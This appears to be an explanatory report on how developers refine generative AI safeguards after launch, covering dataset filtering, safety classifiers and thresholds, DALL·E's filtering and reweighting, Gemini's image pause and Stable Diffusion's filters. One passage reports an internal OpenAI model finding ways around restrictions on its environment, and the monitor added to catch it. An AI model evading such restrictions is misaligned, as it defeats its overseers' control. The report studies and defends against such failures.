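# Refining the safeguards of generative AI products after launch: dataset filters, safety classifiers and model updates

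## How safeguards on generative AI are layered and changed after launch

Generative AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produce text, images or other media in response to users' requests. Their output can also be harmful, such as malware, spam, sexual images of real people, or bad advice to someone in a crisis. Companies therefore put safeguards at several points around the model. Together, these safeguards make up the product's safety stack. Companies keep changing the stack after launch because people use the product in ways they did not foresee during testing, and because the safeguards turn out to block too much or too little.

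OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes the idea of stacking safeguards from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, where an accident requires every layer of defence to fail. If a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in ten, and a separate check independently misses one in ten of those, only one harmful request in a hundred gets through. Often the failures are not independent, so more requests can get through. The checks on the chatbot Claude, for example, are versions of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), so an oddly worded request that gets past the chatbot is more likely than average to get past the checks too.

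### Where a developer can act

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) sorts safety work by time, from model design through training and testing to monitoring after release. Anyone repairing a live product, however, needs to know which part to change and how long that will take. The parts they can change are the training data, the model's behaviour, the checks on inputs and outputs, and the user's account.

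A generative model learns from a very large collection of text or images. Dataset filtering removes some examples from that collection, or gives them less weight, before training begins. According to Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, the company excluded certain websites that commonly contain personal information, such as LinkedIn, when it built its 2023 chat and image features. Filtering is useful because a model has trouble reproducing material that was not in its training data, however cleverly a user asks for it.

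Dataset filtering is the slowest safeguard to change, since a better filter has no effect until the next training run. For example, OpenAI first thought of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as an internal research artifact and filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than it might have. The extra work on filtering went into later models, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Filtering also does nothing about material that a user pastes into the conversation, or about a harmless paragraph that somebody sends to a million people as spam. OpenAI adds that the unwanted categories are hard to define and that filtering can introduce biases, as it did in the image generator DALL·E 2, where the company treated the problem by reweighting the remaining images.

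Model refinement, meaning further training of the main model, changes how the model uses what it has already learned. At Meta, people labelled the model's outputs as safe or unsafe under the company's policies. Meta trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those labels, then trained the main model further to favour outputs that scored well. It used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because a single score handled conflicts between the two badly. For example, an accurate answer to a dangerous request should score high on helpfulness but low on safety.

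Refining a model can change how it answers, which a filter or a block cannot do. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how Claude should respond to mentions of self-harm, so that the model would neither refuse to talk nor misread the user's intent. Refinement takes weeks. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists another for Luna on October 29, with an addendum to the model's system card (the developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards). A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, needs no training and can be released much sooner.

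Refinement tends to improve safeguards but doesn't guarantee that they will work. Jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, may still work on a refined model, and training that improves one behaviour can cause a regression, or measured worsening, in another. The developer also can't refine copies it no longer controls. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can keep the old version indefinitely.

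Safety classifiers add another layer by checking whether a request or an output breaks a policy. A classifier can be a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal states. Google advises developers to use classifiers on inputs, mainly to guard against deliberate attacks, and on outputs, to catch harmful material that the model still produces. When a classifier flags a violation, Meta's system substitutes a prewritten safety message. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases stops the reply. Another option is a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model.

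Classifiers are popular with safety teams partly because they are quick to change. A team can move the threshold, the score above which the system acts, within hours. A new or retrained classifier takes days or weeks. The training may need little data. In a tutorial, Google adapted a small language model with only 200 labelled examples from ETHOS, a collection of online comments marked for hate speech, and reached an F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. With 800 examples the score rose to about 0.84. However, a tutorial dataset is far tidier than a live product, and most of the days or weeks are spent finding out how the classifier behaves outside such a dataset.

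Classifiers make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. When Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, first came out, it gave higher scores to comments that merely mentioned certain identity groups, because abusive comments in the training data mentioned those groups so often. A classifier that looks at one exchange at a time will also miss a pattern spread over hundreds of exchanges, each harmless on its own.

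Account enforcement deals with patterns of activity that look harmful only in aggregate. To find them, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, a method it calls hierarchical summarization. It can then warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes human reviewers who read activity flagged for possible violence in context, since automated systems may detect a signal but miss the intent. If the reviewers find a bannable offence, the company aims to revoke access immediately, ban the user's other accounts and look for attempts to open new ones. Users can appeal. A ban is quick to apply, but it comes after the conduct that justified it. It does little to help a user in distress, and it cannot stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own computer.

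### Thresholds and rare harms

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a classifier performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of violating cases that it catches. A false positive is a harmless request or output that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Teams want high recall and few false positives, but achieving both is difficult, more because violations are rare than because classifiers are bad.

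If 100 of a product's 10 million exchanges are harmful, a classifier that catches 90 of them has a recall of 90%. Even a small error rate on the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges would produce a great many false alarms.

| False positive rate | False alarms | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 50,000 | about 50,090 | 0.18% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | about 5,090 | 1.8% |
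| 0.001% | about 100 | about 190 | 47% |

Even after the tenfold improvement from the first row to the second, more than 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. If people spent one minute reviewing each flag, they would need about 835 hours for the first classifier and about 85 for the second. If the product instead refused every flagged request, the second classifier would block 5,000 harmless exchanges to stop 90 harmful ones. That may be justified for requests for help with a biological weapon but plainly isn't for mild profanity, which is why a developer may set different thresholds for different policies.

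The rates in the table are realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic uses to guard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic, the exchanges of real users with the launched product. According to the paper, this rate and the computing it required limited its use. The new version flagged 0.05%. On 10 million exchanges, the earlier version would produce 38,000 flags and the new one 5,000. Part of the gain came from using two stages, in which a classifier that needs little computing checks every exchange and one that needs more checks only those the first marks as suspicious. In some experiments, the researchers first set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges,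 and then measured how well it withstood attacks.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision on a live product. A developer can estimate precision by having people check a sample of the flagged exchanges. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many harmful exchanges went unflagged, which the developer cannot count. It therefore estimates recall on test examples, which may not resemble future misuse.

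### The repair cycle

Developers find out what to fix through user reports, monitoring and testing. Meta built reporting tools into its apps, had people check the reports against its policies, and used the results in further training. Anthropic groups conversations by topic to learn which harms are common, watches for unusual spikes in account activity, and follows social media and hacker forums where people may discuss misuse. Testing includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and bounties for outsiders who find a weakness. None of these methods would be enough alone. For example, users report answers that upset them, but a user who asked for something harmful and got it has no reason to complain.

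Next, someone has to triage the case by deciding whether it breaks a policy, how serious it is, and which layer should deal with it. Sometimes no policy covers the case, and OpenAI admitted in 2022 that this had slowed its response to misuse. Sometimes the best fix is outside the model. During the 2024 US election campaign, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested when Claude might give outdated information about voting. Anthropic then added a banner directing users to a reliable source. If a problem is urgent, a team can lower a classifier's threshold the same day, accept more false alarms, and raise the threshold again when a better classifier is ready.

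If the repair involves training, the team needs labelled examples of both violations and harmless content that resembles them. Without the harmless examples, the classifier or model will treat the whole subject as forbidden. People do much of this labelling, and OpenAI calls the mental health of those who read toxic material all day an industry-wide challenge.

After changing a safeguard, the team first tests the new version offline on stored examples, including the failure that prompted the repair, older failures that might have come back, and ordinary requests that should pass. Google recommends looking separately at the cases where a safeguard filters too much. The value of these tests depends on the quality of the stored examples. OpenAI found that academic test sets often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice, so it built its own. Some of those academic sets measured one narrow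 thing, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used prompts in a style that real users seldom write.

Even good stored examples come from past traffic, so many teams then test the change on current traffic. They can test a classifier in a shadow run, in which it processes production traffic and the team records its verdicts without acting on them. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report came from a shadow run. This lets developers measure the false alarm rate before it affects users, but they cannot learn from a shadow run how attackers will adapt once the classifier starts blocking content. Developers usually test changes to the model itself through a limited release. GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further to follow users' instructions, both began as private betas.

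After the full launch, the team watches flag rates, complaints and appeals, and can roll back the update to the earlier version if it has done more harm than good. Rolling back a threshold is trivial, but rolling back a model is harder when users have already built habits or software around it, and doing so also brings back the earlier version's faults.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes almost the whole cycle for a model that could work on a task unattended for very long periods and that OpenAI was using only internally. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not covered, including ways around restrictions on its environment. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it for the user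 to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access with cautious settings, which it has since been tuning to interrupt users less.

OpenAI's account is useful for showing the order of events, but it is weaker as a measure of how well the monitor worked. OpenAI does not report the rate at which the monitor caught problems or interrupted harmless work, and it notes that the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

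### Learning from release, and who pays for it

The practice of learning from release is fairly recent. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but at first withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the staged release that followed, in which OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and used the intervals to analyse risks and benefits. Even with staging, OpenAI could not recall a model's parameters once they were public.

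Starting in June 2020, OpenAI let customers send requests to GPT-3 while keeping the model on its own machines. This allowed the company to observe use, cut off a customer, or change the safeguards. Its 2022 account of the experience is largely about its wrong guesses about misuse. OpenAI had prepared above all for political disinformation, but the hundreds of actors it stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. One early safeguard limited the length of generated text because OpenAI expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

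OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. It involves releasing a system, learning from its use, and strengthening the safeguards on that system and the next one. The company now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to a belief that AI would become dangerous in a single jump that people could only practice for. It argues that if progress is continuous, developers can learn from each system about its successor, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This argument holds only if successive systems are alike in the relevant ways, and OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

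Critics have objected that the public suffers the harm from which developers learn. In 2023 Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, found it ironic that people who voiced concern about harm were rapidly releasing the systems responsible for it (AI Now Institute, *The Senate Is Getting a Crash Course on How to Regulate AI*). In April 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a TED audience that the way to build safe systems was to deploy them, "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low" (The Singju Post, *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety*). That same day, 16-year-old Adam Raine took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, his father responded to Altman's remark by asking, "low stakes for who?" (Raine, 2025, *Written Testimony*). He held the chatbot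 responsible for his son's death and asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

The developers' best reply is that some failures show up only after launch. OpenAI argued in 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and the arithmetic of rare events supports this. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, as in the example above, a pilot of 10,000 exchanges would have about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. The pilot would need about 300,000 exchanges to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

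This reply applies to harms that nobody thought to look for, but it fits the Raine case poorly. In 2022 OpenAI had named self-harm as one of the categories that its own classifiers detected, and according to Raine its systems had flagged messages like his son's internally, but nobody called the parents or the authorities. If he is right, the failure came after detection, and OpenAI did not need a public launch to learn that this step mattered. The long-running model of 2026 is evidence for limited and closely watched release, because what OpenAI learned from it came from internal use.

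In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026) and wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company had cancelled a release only days before (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

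OpenAI and Robinson both appeal to the same industries. OpenAI borrows their practice of layering defences, while Robinson's comparison points to their outside regulators, who must approve a reactor or an airliner before it enters service. A developer that holds back its own model makes that decision itself and can decide differently next time.

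## DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3: filtering training images and repairing the side effects

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a small group of users access to its image generator DALL·E 2. It was the first generative product for which a developer documented all three kinds of safeguard: dataset filters, model refinement and safety classifiers. OpenAI also reported that its filters for violent and sexual images had made women rarer in the training data, a side effect it then had to correct.

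### How OpenAI built the filters

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before training, it wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content, since the model might otherwise produce such images even for innocent prompts. Nobody could check that many images by hand, so the company trained classifiers to do it. According to a 2022 OpenAI post, it began with a written specification of each category and a few hundred labelled examples of images that did and didn't belong to it.

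A few hundred examples don't cover the many harmless images that look a little like harmful ones. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps developers choose which images people should label next. (OpenAI also used active learning on live traffic, for its text moderation classifier.)

To reduce false positives, the company set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly every violating image, along with many harmless ones, and then had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the new labels corrected the classifier's false alarms, and the labellers saw fewer disturbing pictures. However, this method can't find violating images that the classifier misses, because the labellers see only what it flags.

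To find which violating images the classifier tended to miss, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled set, and tested each version on the rest. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images and gave those to the labellers. With enough processors, this step took minutes.

When OpenAI ran the finished classifiers on the whole dataset, it favoured recall over precision, choosing a threshold that caught more violating images but also flagged more harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images, several million of them, did not break the content policy.

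To check that the filters worked, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, the first on the full data and the second on the filtered data. The second model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, although OpenAI did not say how much less.

### Why women became rarer

The two models also differed in a way OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

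OpenAI suspected two reasons why the filters removed more images of women. Images of women on the internet may be sexualized more often than images of men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more of them. The classifiers may also have been biased and flagged harmless images of women more readily. To measure the combined effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions, which the filters had not used, before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

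These figures imply that the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%, a modest change compared with what happened with "a ceo". Counts over a whole dataset can hide a much larger change in a particular kind of picture, such as women in business clothes, and the model may exaggerate imbalances in its training data. OpenAI called the word count only a proxy for bias.

### How reweighting works

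OpenAI kept the filters, since loosening them would have let the model learn from more violent and sexual images. To compensate, it gave more weight to the kinds of images the filters had made rarer. The weight multiplies an image's contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A weight of 2 has roughly the same effect as showing the model the image twice.

The method comes from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. They wanted to learn from a large, biased dataset as if it had the balance of a small one they trusted to be representative. OpenAI treated its filtered data as the biased set and its unfiltered data as the reference.

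The right weight for a kind of image is its share of the unfiltered data divided by its share of the filtered data. Nobody can calculate these shares directly for every kind of image, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI sampled equally from the two datasets and trained a classifier to predict which one an image came from. If *u* is the share of the unfiltered data that consists of a certain kind of image, and *f* is its share of the filtered data, Bayes' rule gives:

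P(unfiltered | image) = *u* / (*u* + *f*)

P(filtered | image) = *f* / (*u* + *f*)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the sum and leaves *u* / *f*, the weight OpenAI needs. So if the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2 and the weight is 4.

OpenAI illustrated the idea with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of each, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats now make up two thirds of the remaining photos.

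| | Before filtering | After filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Weighted count after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 100 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Dogs | 100 | 25 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 37.5 |

Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A classifier powerful enough to learn the filter's exact rule would identify all 75 surviving photos as ones that pass it. Each of these photos is one of 200 in the unfiltered data and one of 75 in the filtered data, so each would get the same weight, 75/200, and cats would still outnumber dogs by two to one. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could detect broad categories but couldn't predict with certainty whether the filter would remove a particular image. It used a simple linear classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, its model for matching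 images with text.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the classifier gives 80% when the true figure is 70%, the image gets a weight of 4 instead of 2.3. Choi and colleagues recommend checking the probabilities on held-out data and correcting them before calculating weights. They also warn that uneven weights can make training less stable, though this did not happen in their experiments.

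OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further using the weights. On the prompts where it had seen bias, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The word counts improved as well:

| Word | Change in frequency after filtering | Change after filtering and reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | –14% | –1% |
| "man" | –6% | +1% |

(OpenAI's post lists the two words in the opposite order when it gives the second set of figures, but its earlier figures make clear which is which.)

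Reweighting reduced the change for most of the words that OpenAI checked. However, the goal was only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already generated more images of male chief executives than female ones. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of image that the filter has removed entirely.

### Removing near-duplicate images

OpenAI also found that earlier internal models sometimes reproduced a training image instead of making a new one, which could infringe copyright or expose somebody's private photo. It generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data, ranked them by how closely each resembled the original image, and inspected the closest matches by hand. It found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%.

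Nearly all the copied images were simple graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might contain the same drawing of a clock showing many different times. A model that sees almost the same picture many times has more chances to memorize it, so OpenAI decided to keep only one image from each group of near-duplicates.

Finding duplicates by comparing every image with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI grouped similar images into clusters and compared only those within the same cluster. On a small sample, with 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs. It missed the rest because a cluster boundary separated the two images. Repeating the clustering on different random subsets moved the boundaries, and five rounds found 97%. If the rounds had missed pairs independently, five rounds would have found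 more than 99.9%, so some pairs must be hard to catch wherever the boundaries fall.

Removing duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter, far more than the safety filters had. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, since pictures of a clock at different hours might help it learn to tell the time. It trained one model on the full data and another on the deduplicated data, and human evaluators slightly preferred the second.

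OpenAI then repeated the test with the 50,000 captions and found no copies. It also compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had copied a picture other than the one paired with the caption, and again found none. This is strong evidence that copying is rare in ordinary use. If the model had still copied an image for one caption in 17,000, the test would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The result is weaker evidence about deliberate attempts to extract training images, because OpenAI did not describe any such attempts.

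### What changed during the preview

Once people were using DALL·E 2, OpenAI also improved the text filters and the system for detecting violations around the model. Jang (2022) reported these improvements on May 18 in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, by which time users had created more than 3 million images. The system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations and deactivated the accounts.

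A system whose flags are right 30% of the time is workable for human review but would be a poor basis for automatic bans. The figures don't show how many violations the system missed. OpenAI also asked early users not to share realistic images of faces and to report problematic results. It planned to admit up to 1,000 new users a week while it kept adjusting the safeguards.

User reports helped OpenAI address the bias that remained after reweighting. On July 18, 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". The technique was applied at the system level, outside the model's training, and aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The Daily Beast also found that results for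 prompts describing people became more equal.

The figure of 12 times is hard to interpret without a starting point, because it could describe a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also measures only the benefit. Someone who asks for a picture of a particular historical group may not want more variety, and OpenAI's reported evaluation does not cover such cases.

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the technique worked. Researchers soon noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to some prompts without telling the user, according to a New Scientist report listed in the AI Incident Database. Editing a prompt is quick, but the user may get a picture of something they did not ask for.

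During the preview, OpenAI also began rejecting both uploaded images with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It made its prompt and upload filters more accurate, to block more violations while still leaving room for creative work. It gave no error rates for these changes. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in beta the same month.

### Why DALL·E 3 kept more of the training images

For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT, OpenAI reconsidered its preference for removing too much. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against generating women. Reweighting had compensated for missing images by giving similar ones more weight in training,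 whereas looser filters allowed those images to stay in the data.

The model trained with the looser filter could still produce sexual content, sometimes for innocent prompts such as a request for the face of a shocked woman or a person having a picnic. OpenAI saw this for both sexes, but particularly for women. It therefore relied on other safeguards as well. ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it, classifiers and lists of blocked words checked the text, and another classifier checked each finished image. OpenAI still layered its safeguards this way in April 2026 for ChatGPT Images 2.0.

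The image check mattered most, because testers found that harmless-looking prompts could get past the text checks. To build the image check, OpenAI first labelled an image as sexual if a text classifier had flagged its prompt. Many of these labels were wrong, since a flagged prompt can produce a harmless image. OpenAI cleaned up the labels with a commercial image classifier from Microsoft, after checking 1,024 images by hand to choose a threshold.

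The classifier also missed pictures with only a small offensive area. OpenAI made training examples by pasting part of a sexual image onto a harmless one, covering a fifth of it. It pasted harmless images onto other harmless images in the same way, so that the classifier could not just learn to detect pasting. Finally, it had the classifier examine three overlapping sections of each picture and act on the most suspicious one. Each row of the table adds a change to the version above it.

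| Version of the classifier | Recall on images from early users | Recall on 64 difficult images | False positive rate on a separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Cleaner labels | 89.8% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pasted examples | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Three sections per image | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

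The final version caught 50 of the 64 difficult images, compared with one for the first version. It also raised fewer false alarms, which lowering the threshold could not have achieved. Much of the improvement came from cleaner labels. A false positive rate of about 10% would be intolerable on ordinary traffic, but the test set may not resemble that traffic, and the system card gives no figure for harmless images blocked after launch.

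When the classifier flagged a picture, the system could run the prompt again and steer the model away from what had triggered the flag, so the user could get a suitable picture instead of a refusal. On prompts OpenAI had chosen because they tended to produce unintended sexual images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7%.

Safeguards against images of public figures came with more refusals. OpenAI tested the updated safeguards on 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce such images. About 0.7% produced an image of a public figure, while ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image component refused another 29.0%. Some users whose prompts were refused may have wanted something harmless, but the system card doesn't include a count of them.

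Later research supports using several layers of safeguards, although it did not test OpenAI's filters. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They gave each trained version 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe images and 1,000 safe prompts. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% of the outputs were unsafe. Removing every image flagged by their classifier lowered this to 16.6%, and removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers lowered it only to 13.6%. A model can apparently combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful image. On the safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data.

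Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not reduce image quality on three automated measures, but none of these measures tracks who appears in the images. One of them, ImageReward, is a reward model trained to score images as people would. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) shows that adjusting images to score better on ImageReward made diverse subjects converge on white ones. A filter could therefore cause the side effect that OpenAI found without lowering any of these scores.

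### Corrections that went too far

In DALL·E 3's early trial, most pictures of people showed someone who looked white, young and female. OpenAI responded by instructing ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions when a prompt didn't specify what people looked like. Early versions added too much, and one request for tiny potato kings ruling over a potato kingdom produced a crowd that included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles.

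OpenAI also tried passing prompts through a second language model, which made the rewriting follow OpenAI's guidelines more closely. On an internal scale whose scores are meaningful only relative to one another, the best setup with a second model scored 77.1, adjusting ChatGPT's instructions alone scored 64.0, and the original instructions scored 60.8. OpenAI launched with the adjusted instructions alone because a second model would have made the product slower and more complicated.

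Google made a similar mistake in a public product. In early February 2024, it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes how users soon shared historically inaccurate pictures that showed people of various ethnicities and often left out white people. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on February 22, about three weeks after launch.

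The next day Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which makes sense for a prompt like "football players", but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts entirely. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

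A test for variety alone would have counted many of the inaccurate pictures as successes. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a benchmark that measures both variety and historical accuracy. Its prompts request pictures of the people who took part in a historical event, with an added instruction to make them diverse. The researchers tested DALL·E 3 but had to leave out Gemini, because Google had switched the feature off.

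Images of people returned about six months later, at the end of August 2024, with a new model called Imagen 3. Google announced early access in *New in Gemini*, starting with paying users in English. It had improved its test sets and done more red-teaming. It did not allow realistic images of identifiable people, any images of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google published no measurements with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how much accuracy had improved. The pause had stopped the errors immediately, but it had also prevented people from using Gemini to make harmless pictures of people during those six months.

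### Which groups filters exclude

OpenAI's two explanations for the loss of images of women, sexualized source images and biased classifiers, are hard to separate. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that women made up 35% of the images in one annotated collection but 52% of those flagged by the safety checker of Stable Diffusion, another image generator. An image of a woman was about twice as likely to be flagged as any other image. Some of those flags may have been correct. Researchers often check this with another detector of sexual images, but *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) warns that such detectors tend to flag women more than men.

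Filters unrelated to safety can also exclude people unevenly. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) studied a common filter that uses CLIP to keep images whose captions match them well. Among pictures with a single face, software identified 42% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 64% more afterwards. These figures are approximate because software that guesses gender from a face makes mistakes. The filter also removed captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" at higher rates than captions with most other identity terms.

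Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that similar filters reduced cultural diversity even when applied to 100 billion examples.

Experiments with text show that the direction of the bias depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. A list of banned words, mostly sexual ones, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%. A filter that kept only pages resembling those popular on Reddit removed a larger share of the mentions of Western men (45%) than of Western women (33%). A developer therefore has to measure the effect of its own filter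 rather than assume that it matches OpenAI's.

DALL·E 3's approach of filtering less and checking more does not avoid the problem either, because the checks can have the same bias. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four training-data filters with three classifiers that developers use on live products. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, they measured how often each system flagged those mentioning each group.

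| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned-word list (training data) | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard (live products) | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |

Using both systems could therefore remove much of what a model might learn about a group and then block some of what remains.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This probably overstates the error rate on ordinary text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. One of the live classifiers also found 2,948 sentences with toxic or demeaning content that all four filters had missed.

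Some developers still prefer to remove too much rather than too little. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset of more than 100 million pictures, excludes any image that at least one of its detectors flagged, and its developers accepted the extra false positives. OpenAI's experience suggests that developers should then count who is missing from the filtered data. Outsiders can seldom do this for language models, because developers have mostly stopped publishing their filtering code and its results, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports.

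## Stable Diffusion and LAION: correcting a dataset and a model already released

OpenAI ran DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on its own servers, so a new filter reached every user at once. Stability AI, a London startup, released its image generator Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model in August 2022. The company could therefore publish better versions later, but it could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

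### Why the output filter protects only those who keep it

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with an output filter called the Safety Checker. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme* describes how it compares each finished image with a fixed, hidden list of concepts considered not safe for work.

The checker is separate software that scans each picture after the model has made it. When a company runs both on its own servers, users never receive the pictures the checker blocks. On a home computer, the owner decides what software to run and can use the model without the checker. The checker still helps people who don't want to see nude images by accident, and businesses that keep it in the apps they build on the model, but it does little to stop someone who wants such images. A better checker has the same limit, since it works only for people who install it. Kumar,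 Deria and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that an output filter leaves the model itself as capable of producing harmful images as before.

### Tightening and loosening the data filter

Users can't switch off a data filter, because it determines what the model learns. The first Stable Diffusion models had little protection of this kind. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of online platforms, said the developers had trained the models on a broad cross-section of the public dataset LAION-5B. This included images that the dataset's own classifier had rated as very probably unsafe.

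Stability AI trained version 2.0, released in November 2022, from scratch. Each image in LAION-5B has a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI filtered the images at a threshold of 0.1, which its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls conservative.

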